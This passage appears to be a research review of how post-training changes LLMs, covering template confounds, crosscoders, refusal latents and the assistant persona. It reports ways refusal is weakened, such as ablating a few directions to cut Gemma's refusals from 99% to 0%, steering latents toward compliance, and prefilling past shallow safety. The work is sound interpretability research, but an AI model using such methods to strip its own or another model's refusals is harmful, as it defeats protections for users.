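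In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) asked whether post-training had given the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B-Base the philosophical vocabulary it used to answer open questions such as "what fascinates you?" The base model produces gibberish in response to chat-formatted prompts, so they compared its answers to plain prompts with the chat model's answers to formatted ones. The word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the chat model's answers and under 9% of the base model's. They acknowledge that this comparison mixes the effect of post-training with the handling of the template.

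Jang and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every model the same prompt of worked examples, which a base model can follow. That works for behaviour that doesn't depend on the chat template, but refusal might depend on it.

Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, measured how much the mismatch distorts comparisons of activations. The study used the base and chat checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 200 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, weapons and fraud, and 200 harmless factual questions as controls. Nakamura ran each prompt through both checkpoints, once as plain text and once in the chat model's template, and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. With h for an activation, four differences follow:

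- naive: h_chat(template) − h_base(plain)
- template-matched: h_chat(template) − h_base(template)
- within-chat: h_chat(template) − h_chat(plain)
- difference-in-differences: the template-matched difference on a harmful prompt, minus the average template-matched difference on the control prompts

The naive difference compares the two models with each run in its usual way. The within-chat difference measures how much the template alone affects the chat model. The difference-in-differences method comes from economics, where researchers subtract the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated one.

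Suppose, as an invented example, that each activation has only two numbers. The template shifts activations by (4, 0). Chat training shifts them by (2, 0) on every prompt and adds (0, 1) on harmful prompts only. If the base model's activation on plain text is (0, 0), its activation in the template is (4, 0). The chat model's activation in the same template is (6, 0) on harmless prompts and (6, 1) on harmful ones. The refusal direction is the chat model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones, which here is (0, 1).

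| Difference on a harmful prompt | Calculation | Result | Cosine with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | (6, 1) − (0, 0) | (6, 1) | 0.16 |
| Template-matched | (6, 1) − (4, 0) | (2, 1) | 0.45 |
| Difference-in-differences | (2, 1) − (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Matching the template removes the 4. The 2 remains because chat training changed the model's response to every prompt, and only subtracting the controls removes it.

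### What the corrected comparison found

For each kind of difference, Nakamura put the results for all the harmful prompts into one matrix and took its SVD. The table gives the effective rank (here, the number of leading directions that hold 95% of the squared size) and the cosine between the strongest direction and the refusal direction. Both are averages over layers.

| Model | Rank, naive | Rank, template-matched | Rank, diff-in-diff | Cosine, naive | Cosine, template-matched | Cosine, diff-in-diff |
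|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 12 | 41 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34 | 17 | 43 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34 | 16 | 59 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The mismatched template inflated the effective rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, but correcting the template barely changed the cosine. This is because the two measures depend on different parts of the formatting effect.

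The naive difference equals the template-matched one plus h_base(template) − h_base(plain), which is the base model's own reaction to the template. In the template, the last token is the same for every prompt. On plain text it is whatever word or punctuation mark ends the request. The extra term therefore varies from prompt to prompt, which probably accounts for many of the extra directions. (In the invented example the template effect is constant, so it would tilt the strongest direction without adding new ones.)

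Once the varying part is removed, most of what remains is a single shift common to all the prompts, and a few directions are enough to describe it. Subtracting the average from the matrix before the SVD raises the number of directions needed to between 76 and 80. The same shift occurs on the control prompts, so the strongest direction has little to do with harm. Nakamura attributes it to leftover formatting. Using the same template for both models gives them identical text, but only the chat model has been trained to interpret the markers.

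The difference-in-differences does not make the shift simpler, since its effective rank is close to the naive one for Llama and higher for the other two models. Its high cosine with the refusal direction is also less of a discovery than it looks. Averaged over the prompts, it equals

(chat_harmful − base_harmful) − (chat_control − base_control) = (chat_harmful − chat_control) − (base_harmful − base_control)

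and the first bracket on the right is the refusal direction itself. Some agreement was therefore guaranteed by arithmetic.

The cosine's shortfall from 1 may be more informative, because it can arise when the base model already responds differently to the two sets of prompts. Suppose that in the invented example the base model's activations on harmful prompts differed from those on the other prompts by (1, 0), perhaps because the subjects differ. The refusal direction would become (1, 1), the difference-in-differences would stay at (0, 1), and the cosine would drop to 0.71 without any error in the method. This kind of existing difference could partly explain Qwen's 0.50, as could a mismatch between the strongest direction and the average.

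Nakamura's harmful prompts are requests to do something, while the controls are factual questions. If chat training changed how a model handles requests in general, subtracting the controls would not remove that change, and it would look like a response to harm.

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Nakamura also removed the strongest template-matched ones from the chat model's activations in a band of middle layers. With three directions removed, the refusal rate on 100 new harmful prompts fell from 99% to 0% for Gemma, from 96% to 54% for Qwen and from 97% to 80% for Llama. With three random directions removed, all three models still refused at least 94% of the prompts.

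The strongest of these directions is mostly the shift that harmful and harmless prompts share, and in Gemma, removing it alone stopped the refusals. Refusal in Gemma therefore seems to depend on something that chat training does to every prompt. The test measured only refusals, not how well the models still answered ordinary questions, so the models may have lost other abilities too.

The order of the singular values was a poor guide to which directions mattered. Removing Llama's second-strongest direction alone left refusals at 99%, while removing the top 20 cut them to 10%. A low effective rank is not a sign of safety training either, since contrasts in Llama between English and French, or between questions and statements, needed only about 32 to 35 of the 4,096 possible directions. Nakamura also trained small networks to the same effective rank and found that their learned behaviour survived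 the removal of many directions in one case and collapsed in another.

### From activations to weights

The weight difference Δ is computed without a prompt, so using the wrong template cannot distort it. The inflated ranks that Nakamura found in naive comparisons therefore do not mean that published ranks of Δ are too high by the same factor. The shared shift does carry over to Δ, because learning to read the template is a real effect of post-training. Choosing prompts carefully for a later test does not remove this effect from Δ.

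The low ranks do not carry over either. For one weight matrix with input a,

W_chat a_chat − W_base a_base = Δ a_chat + W_base (a_chat − a_base)

The first term is the direct effect of this matrix's Δ. The second is the change that arrives from earlier layers. A difference in activations therefore reflects changes to many matrices, and it reflects them only along the inputs that the chosen prompts produce. This helps explain why 12 to 17 directions describe most of the activation shift on harmful prompts, while it took more than half of the directions in the SFT update that Altaf examined to reach 90% of its squared size. The two results come from different models and use different criteria, but the gap between them is large.

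A difference-in-differences for weights would train a control model with the same template and ordinary requests but no safety examples, then subtract its weight change from the chat model's. This would remove much of what the two training runs have in common, but public pairs of base and chat checkpoints don't include such a control.

The same confound affects tests of whether a weight edit worked, because those tests still use prompts. For RESTA, the method that restores safety by adding a vector, *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) reports attack success rates on Llama 2 from 2.3% to 66.9%, depending on how the templates matched. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) found that further fine-tuning consistently weakened a chat model's safety when the test used the same template as the training. Both results would make sense if a weight change had the strongest effect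 on prompts in the format used to train it. If so, a safety score from a single template is weak evidence about what the weights contain.

### Which words change

The format of a reply also includes how it opens, lists its points and ends. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how much of a chat model's output differs from its base model's in these respects. They had the chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and recorded how the base model ranked the chat model's token.

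For Llama 2 7B, the chat model's token was also the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of models, the base model ranked only about 5 to 8% of the chat model's tokens lower than third. Many of these were words that organise a reply or set its tone, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", or that begin a refusal or warning, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Both models mostly ranked the words that carried the information first. In one example, these included "Chihuahua", the answer to the question, and the dog's weight and length.

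The differences were largest at the start of a reply and shrank as it went on. After about five tokens, the chat model's choice was on average among the base model's top five. The team concluded that post-training mainly teaches the style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from pretraining. To support this, they gave base models a system prompt and three example answers in an assistant's style. In their evaluation, strong base models prompted this way matched or surpassed Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat.

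The percentages understate how much the behaviour changes, because the base model is always given the chat model's answer so far. Once the chat model has written "I cannot", the base model will readily continue with a refusal. A 50-token refusal in which only the first token differed would count as 98% unchanged, even if the base model on its own would have answered the request. The ranking also ignores probability, so it can miss a model giving the same top answer a much higher probability, as Qwen2.5 did in the experiment by Jang and colleagues.

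The list of changed words is better evidence that Δ mixes style with safety. "However" can introduce a second point or a warning, and "sorry" can be a polite phrase or the start of a refusal, so counting tokens can't separate style from safety. The concentration of changes at the start of replies is also ambiguous, because that is where a model has to recognise that it should answer at all. Lin and colleagues observed that base models often repeat the question or make up further questions instead of answering.

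Later work treated the same pattern as a weakness of safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of the output, enough to start a refusal. A model without safety training became nearly as safe as a safety-trained one when it was made more likely to begin with a refusal phrase. But the protection fails easily if the reply begins another way. On this account, much of a model's apparent safety in standard tests is a habit of opening replies with certain words.

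But the model may still detect harmful content later in a reply, even if its words don't show it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the assistant header's tokens partway through replies and examined the activations there. As the reply grew longer, harmful and harmless content became easier to tell apart at these tokens but harder at the last ordinary token.

### Safety information at the template tokens

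Refusal may depend more directly on the template. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, studied the *template region*, the tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. A language model carries information only forwards through a text, so only the markers after the user's message can hold information about the whole message.

One study compared harmful and harmless instructions of equal length in chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. On harmful instructions, the models' attention (the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens) shifted from the instruction towards the template tokens. To test whether this shift mattered, the study used *activation patching*, which replaces internal states from one input with those from another and measures the effect. Replacing the states at the template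 tokens with those from a harmless request moved the models much further towards compliance than replacing the states in the instruction did. The study concluded that the first decision to comply or refuse relies mainly on information gathered at the template tokens, which makes safety training fragile.

The patching result also has an explanation that is not specific to safety. The template tokens come after the request, so they may hold a summary of it. Patching the instruction while leaving this summary in place would have little effect, whatever the summary was about. The same tokens might also encode the language or length of the reply. The shift in attention is better evidence for a link with safety because it comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, but attention alone does not show what a model does with the information.

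On either reading, the template cannot be cleanly stripped from Δ to leave only the safety training. The weight changes that teach a model to collect information at the assistant header probably support both ordinary replies and refusals. Removing them as formatting could therefore weaken refusal, while keeping them as part of the safety training would also retain much of what makes the model answer at all. The same overlap appears in comparisons of the two checkpoints' internal concepts, where many of the concepts found only in the chat model are active on template tokens.

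## Concepts found in the chat model and missing from the base model

If post-training taught a model new concepts, such as "the user wants a summary" or "this request is harmful", they should show up in the chat model's activations but not in the base model's. Finding such concepts is one aim of *model diffing*, the study of what fine-tuning changed inside a model. The main tool is the *crosscoder*, a dictionary of concepts learned from the activations of two models at once.

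### How a crosscoder works

Language models seem to represent many more concepts than an activation has dimensions. The usual explanation is that each concept has its own direction, and that directions can overlap without much confusion because only a few concepts are active at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* therefore approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, whose entries are called *latents*. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one concept.

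A crosscoder does the same for two models. Let h_base(x) and h_chat(x) be the activations of the two checkpoints at the same layer on the same text x. A shared encoder computes one strength for each latent j:

f_j(x) = ReLU( e_j,base · h_base(x) + e_j,chat · h_chat(x) + b_j )

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same strengths:

ĥ_base(x) = Σ f_j(x) d_j,base + c_base

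ĥ_chat(x) = Σ f_j(x) d_j,chat + c_chat

Training minimises the errors of both reconstructions plus a sparsity penalty, which keeps most latents inactive:

penalty = μ Σ f_j(x) ( ‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖ )

Here ‖d‖ is the length of a direction and μ sets the weight of the penalty. If a concept exists only in the chat model, a base direction for it would add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training should shrink that direction to zero.

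Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic and sorted latents by the relative lengths of their two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write this *relative decoder norm* as

R_j = ½ [ 1 + ( ‖d_j,chat‖ − ‖d_j,base‖ ) / max( ‖d_j,chat‖, ‖d_j,base‖ ) ]

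A latent counts as base-only if R is below 0.1, shared if R is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if R is above 0.9. A latent whose base and chat directions are equally long has R = 0.5. A chat-only latent need not be completely absent from the base model, because its base direction can be up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and the rest were shared. Some base-only latents represented conversations at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But most exclusive latents were hard to interpret, and the team presented the results as preliminary.

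Part of the problem is that latents compete for space in the dictionary. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. A shared latent reduces the error for both models, so an exclusive latent has to combine several concepts to be equally useful. The team therefore set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as explicitly shared and gave them a lower penalty. Most of the exclusive latents then became interpretable, and they concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. The fine-tuned model was "helpful-only", meaning it was trained to assist but not to refuse, so post-training can evidently produce many exclusive latents without safety training.

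### Latents that only look chat-only

Minder and colleagues found two ways the sparsity penalty can make a concept look exclusive to the chat model when the base model also has it.

The first is *complete shrinkage*. If a concept contributes less to the base model's activations than to the chat model's, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero. The concept is still present in the base activations, but in the part that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

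The other is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same direction d with strength α. A single shared latent adds α(‖d‖ + ‖d‖) to the sparsity penalty. The chat-only and base-only latents add α‖d‖ each, which gives the same total, and they reconstruct the activations equally well, so the training loss doesn't favor the shared latent.

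To detect both errors, the team developed *latent scaling*. It takes the chat direction of a latent and finds the multiple β that best explains the base model's activations:

β_base = argmin over β of Σ_i ‖ β f_j(x_i) d_j,chat − h_base(x_i) ‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

β_base = Σ_i f_j(x_i) ( d_j,chat · h_base(x_i) ) / ( ‖d_j,chat‖² Σ_i f_j(x_i)² )

The same calculation with the chat activations gives β_chat, and the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat measures how much of the latent is present in the base model. Suppose a latent is active with strength 1 on 100 tokens. If the chat model's activations contain the concept on all 100 and the base model's contain it at the same size on 40, then ν = 0.4.

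The team repeated the calculation separately on the reconstruction errors and the reconstructions to distinguish shrinkage from decoupling. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, so it raises the error ratio. Decoupling leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction, where other latents account for it, so it raises the reconstruction ratio. The team counted a chat-only latent as genuinely chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

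The remedy, *BatchTopK*, replaces the penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active. For each batch of texts, it keeps only the strongest latents, up to an average of k per token, and sets the rest to zero. Long directions no longer add to the loss, so training no longer pushes useful base directions to zero. Splitting a shared concept into two latents now uses two of the limited active slots instead of one, which discourages decoupling.

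The main experiment compared the base and chat checkpoints of Google's Gemma 2 2B at layer 13 of 26. Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time. The one with the L1 penalty had 3,176 latents labelled chat-only, and the BatchTopK one had 134. The table also gives results for other pairs of models, where a latent counts as false if its ratio was above 0.6.

| Models compared | Chat-only, L1 | False | Chat-only, BatchTopK | False |
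|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more RL | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

(In the last two rows, "chat-only" means exclusive to the further-trained model.)

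For the Gemma base and chat pair, the BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 latents with ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder, so its small counts don't mean that it found fewer real differences. To compare equal numbers, the team also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms. At every threshold, more of these passed the scaling test than of the 3,176 L1 latents.

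The number of concepts "missing from the base model" depends on the measure and the threshold. Even the BatchTopK latent with the highest relative norm, 0.953, has a base direction about 9% as long as its chat direction. BatchTopK also favours shared latents. For example, it selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Letting each model select its latents separately produced more chat-only latents, but the number that passed the test did not increase.

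### What the chat-specific latents represent

Several of the 134 latents concern refusal. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, another on stereotypes about groups of people, and a third on sensitive subjects in general. A fourth becomes active after the model has refused. Other latents respond to false statements by the user, missing information, jokes, requests to rewrite a text, and the length of reply the user asks for. Minder and colleagues checked their interpretations on pairs of similar prompts. The table shows some of these prompts with the latent's highest activation on each, along with the reconstruction ratio, where 0 means the concept is absent from the base model.

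| The latent responds to | Active on | Weak or inactive on | Activations on template tokens | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | "I really don't like french people!" (47.9) | "How to build a bomb?" (0) | 32% | 0.25 |
| Questions about the model's own feelings | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) | 28% | 0.43 |
| Requests for a summary | "Summarize the following text" (100.6) | "Critique the following text" (16.7) | 50% | 0.20 |
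| Requests for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe (82.2) | A one-sentence recipe (0) | 93% | 0.08 |
| Information the model cannot access | "What is the current Gold price?" (52.4) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) | 39% | 0.25 |

The team chose these examples because they were interpretable, so the number of refusal latents among them doesn't show how much of post-training concerns refusal. The latent for questions about the model's feelings, at 0.43 in the last column, passes the test for being chat-specific even though something like it is partly present in the base model.

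Adding a refusal latent's direction to the chat model's activations can make it object to a harmless question. Asked "How do I make cheese?" with the direction for harmful instructions added, the model replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home because of the knowledge and safety precautions involved. With the direction for stereotypes added instead, at five times the strength, it warned about harmful stereotypes. Both times, it then explained how to make cheese. The model evidently has more than one internal trigger for refusal, and each leads to a different justification.

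About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens. An earlier replication of Anthropic's method also suggests that the template matters. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* compared the same two Gemma checkpoints but wrapped conversations in plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, because the official template often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues found 265 chat-only latents among the 16,384 in this crosscoder, or 1.6%, compared with 4.3% in their own L1 version. They suggest two possible reasons, the missing template and the smaller dictionary. In their Llama experiments, they also replaced some template tokens with ordinary symbols such as "####", because the embeddings of those tokens differ greatly between the Llama checkpoints. The Llama counts therefore probably leave out part of what the chat models learned about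 their template.

### How much of the chat model's behaviour the latents explain

An interpretable latent might still have little effect on what the model writes. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at layer 13, modified them with the crosscoder, and passed them through the remaining layers of the chat model. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. The test used 512 requests from a general conversation dataset, with replies written by the chat model.

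Replacing the base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction, using all the latents, cut the gap by 59% over whole replies and by 78% over the second to tenth tokens. The figures are almost the same for both crosscoders, which suggests that they capture about the same amount of the difference but divide it differently among their latents.

The figures include shared latents, which can also differ in direction or length between the models. To test the latents most specific to the chat model, the team split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms into a top and a bottom half. Adding the top half to the base activations cut the early gap by 50%, and adding the bottom half cut it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher relative norms closed no more of the gap than the other half, and sometimes less. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling identified the important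 ones nearly as well as BatchTopK did.

The crosscoders' latents capture the opening of a reply fairly well but leave out much of what shapes the rest. Transferring only the part of the chat activations that a crosscoder had failed to reconstruct reduced the gap over whole replies slightly more than transferring the reconstruction did. Over the first nine tokens, the unreconstructed part reduced it much less than the reconstruction. The gap was more than three times as large on these early tokens as over whole replies, which fits the finding by Lin and colleagues that chat and base models differ most at the start.

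Using the chat model's activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else worked as well as using the top half of the latents, or slightly better. The activations at the template tokens may also hold a summary of the request, which the test transfers along with the format, so this result doesn't mean that half of the early difference is formatting.

The test also uses the chat model's own layers above layer 13, so the gap excludes whatever post-training changed there. Most requests in a general conversation dataset are harmless, so refusal latents probably had little influence on these percentages. The interpretations and the causal test come from the middle layer of one small model, but the comparison of L1 with BatchTopK also covers Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters.

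### New concepts and old ones in new uses

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. For example, the base model might represent danger when processing a news report about a bombing, while the chat model also represents it when a user asks how to build a bomb. A latent that is active only on users' requests would look chat-specific, even though the base model already has the concept.

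There are signs that the chat model uses some of the base model's existing concepts in new contexts. The L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent with almost the same direction (cosine above 0.9). In 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts. Decoupling explains the pairs that are active together, but the rest look like concepts that both models represent in the same way and use on different texts. Lindsey and colleagues also found a few thousand shared latents whose directions differed strongly between the two models, and suspected that the fine-tuned model used an existing concept in a new way. Base models also refuse some harmful requests, so even a refusal latent may not be new.

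*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tries to determine whether reasoning models learn new reasoning skills or learn when to use ones the base model already has. It builds a hybrid from the base model, a set of directions that trigger particular reasoning steps in it, and a classifier that selects when to apply each direction. It then measures how much of the reasoning model's performance the hybrid recovers. A similar experiment on chat models could test how much of refusal consists of learning when to use something the base model already has.

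*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) changes the crosscoder itself, dividing its dictionary in advance into latents exclusive to the first model, latents exclusive to the second, and shared latents. For each exclusive latent, it fixes the other model's direction at zero. This leaves more room for differences between the models. But because the researchers imposed the zero, it is no longer evidence that the other model lacks the concept, and a separate check such as latent scaling is still necessary.

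Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed their method for small changes, which ordinary crosscoders tend to overlook because they contribute little to the reconstruction error. They reserve 80% of the latents for differences between the models and add a loss term that trains those latents to predict the difference in activations:

L_Δ = ‖ ( h_tuned − h_start ) − ( D_tuned − D_start ) z ‖²

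where D_tuned and D_start are the two decoders and z holds the strengths of the reserved latents. (The difference here is between activations, not weights.) Part of the training text consists of replies by both models, each of which the team runs through both models.

Researchers tested the method on ten models fine-tuned to have a known oddity, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give harmful advice. The method found latents that could produce or suppress the trained behaviour in all ten models, while earlier crosscoders did so for four to six. The evidence was weakest for a model trained to prefer cats, where changing the latent had inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. In a control with two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, no latent looked specific to either copy.

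For the models that gave harmful advice, adding the main latent's direction to the starting model made it give such advice too. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the capability was already present but normally inactive. A second latent controlled refusal. Strengthening it made both models refuse harmless questions, and weakening it made them comply with harmful ones. Training on a narrow dataset of bad advice had therefore also changed how the models refuse. But the starting models were already chat models, so the results don't show whether the refusal direction existed before post-training.

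### Comparing replies instead of activations

Finding these differences may not require looking inside the models being compared. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that use only the models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts. In one, a language model describes how each pair of replies differs, and software groups the descriptions into general statements about the two models. In the other, a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder processes the replies, and the method picks out the latents whose frequency differs most between the two sets of replies. The team checked the resulting statements on 500 new prompts.

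The two methods were about equally accurate, but the first gave more general descriptions. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, the first method identified the newer version's use of tables to organise information, while the second identified its greater use of pipe and hyphen characters. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by contrast, the autoencoder had found bigger differences than two language-model baselines, at lower cost. Kempf and colleagues used an improved baseline, which may explain the disagreement.

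Many of the differences were in formatting. The share of replies with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between the two Gemini versions, and the share with mathematical notation rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. A version of Qwen2.5 7B that researchers fine-tuned on risky financial advice wrote replies averaging 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. Its harmful advice was also detectable, but the statement describing it applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts. On ordinary prompts, a change in length or layout can be much easier to notice than a change that matters for safety.

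Neither method detected that a version of Gemma 2 9B assumed its user was a woman, because its replies to these prompts never stated the assumption. Comparing replies reveals only the differences that the chosen prompts bring out. None of the pairs consisted of a base and a chat checkpoint, where formatting differences would probably be even larger.

### From concepts to weights

Activations at layer 13 combine the effects of many weight matrices, and a crosscoder does not identify which of them produced a latent, so its latents cannot be read as a list of the parts of Δ. Different changes to the weights could produce a chat-specific latent for harmful requests. Δ could create a new detector, connect an existing detector to the assistant header, or strengthen a signal from an earlier layer.

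Counting latents doesn't measure how much of Δ they account for. An important concept may need only a small weight change, as preference training in the Olmo models suggests, and two latents that respond to different prompts may depend on the same changed weights. The separate latents for refusal and for summaries show that the chat model distinguishes these situations, but they don't show that someone could remove one from Δ and keep the other.

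*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gets closer to the weights. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a block that processes each token's activation separately. The method keeps the base model's MLP and trains a sparse dictionary T to supply what fine-tuning added:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_tuned(x)

Both MLPs receive the same input x, so the difference between their outputs comes only from the part of Δ inside that MLP. The concepts in T therefore describe what those weight changes do at a known place in the model. But the adapters leave out changes to the attention weights, which would help gather a request's content at the template tokens. If the adapters' training text contained few harmful requests, the dictionary could also miss changes that matter for refusal.

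## The assistant persona and its answering habits

Chat models usually present themselves as one character, a polite and helpful AI assistant. A base model has already learned to continue text by teachers, consultants, novelists and forum users, so post-training might only need to make one kind of voice the default. Δ would then encode less new material than if post-training had to build the character from nothing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest statement of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out one of them and refines it.

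### An assistant made from steering vectors

If the base model can already produce the assistant character, a small change might be enough to elicit it. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this on Qwen3-4B-Base with *steering vectors*, which are lists of numbers added to a model's activations while it generates text. The author kept all the weights frozen and trained one vector for each of the 36 layers, or three per layer in some runs, to reduce next-token prediction error on conversations from Ai2's SFT data for Tülu 3. That makes at most 276,000 trainable numbers, or about 0.007% of the model's size.

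This is a much more limited change than Δ. At the output of one weight matrix with input h, the two changes are

Wh + Δh (weight difference)

Wh + s (steering vector)

Δh depends on the input, but s is the same for every token and prompt, so whatever makes a steered reply fit the question must come from the frozen layers.

Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the results on 25 tasks for instruction following, helpfulness, coherence and the use of the token that ends a turn. The best vectors brought the base model close to the official chat version. It consistently called itself an AI assistant and ended its turns far more reliably than without the vectors. Its main weakness was long or repetitive conversations. With one of the better sets of vectors, trained on 1,250 conversations and applied at 1.5 times normal strength, the model typically lasted six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's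 messages as well. Vectors trained on 20,000 conversations were worse at ending turns, perhaps because they were also trained to predict what users write. Increasing the vectors' strength also affected more than the persona. At three times normal strength the model tended to answer in Spanish, and at about four times it stopped immediately.

The experiment covers one small model and did not test safety, and the author warns that the scores did not always match their own impression of the replies. Qwen3 is also recent enough that its pretraining text probably included many chatbot transcripts, so an older base model might respond less well. Above all, the experiment shows what is enough to produce an assistant, but post-training may do something different. The vectors had lengths of about 0.5 in the early layers, while the activations of the base and chat models mostly had lengths of 400 to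 1,000. The author takes this gap as a sign that adding the vectors works very differently from post-training.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character inside finished chat models. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, with five system prompts for each role and the same 240 questions. They discarded replies that didn't express the role and averaged each role's activations over the rest. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most. Bards, ghosts and other fanciful characters were at one end of the main direction, and evaluators and consultants were at the other, close to the default assistant. The roles were arranged very similarly along this direction in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

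The team defined the *Assistant Axis* more directly, as the difference between two averages:

a = mean activation as the default assistant − mean activation over fully played roles

Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to stop identifying as an AI. For example, when Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in this direction made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful role. Most of this reduction came from harmless answers, and the rest from refusals.

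Post-training evidently made the assistant a chat model's usual character, but the model's position on this axis still shifts with the conversation. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional conversations and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away from it. The latest user message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. The team also tried setting a lower limit, changing the activations only when their position on the axis fell below a typical value. For Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies to the role-based prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

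Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis exists before post-training by extracting it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and adding it to the base models. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". With the axis added, they more often described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and friendly traits, and less often mentioned religious purposes. The axis therefore already had a related meaning in the base models, where it was associated with helpful people. The team concludes that it became associated with being an AI during post-training.

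They also ran the Gemma chat model's role-play replies through its base checkpoint and found almost the same main directions. This is weaker evidence, because both checkpoints processed the same text, written by the chat model. It shows that the base model distinguishes these characters when they appear in its input, but not that it would write in their voices.

Some of these directions form very early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Usable directions appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, although the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. Directions from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about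 0.3 with their final versions. Post-training evidently left these directions working, but that does not prove that it produced the chat model's default behaviour by moving activations along them.

### "As a language model"

The assistant character often answers personal questions with a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI". Maczan (2026) measured how much of this habit depends on the chat template in *As a Language Model*. The study used eight pairs of base and chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It ran the chat models both with their template and on plain text, and the base models on plain text only. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the replies. The table gives averages for ten prompts that invite a model to talk about itself, each repeated ten times per model.

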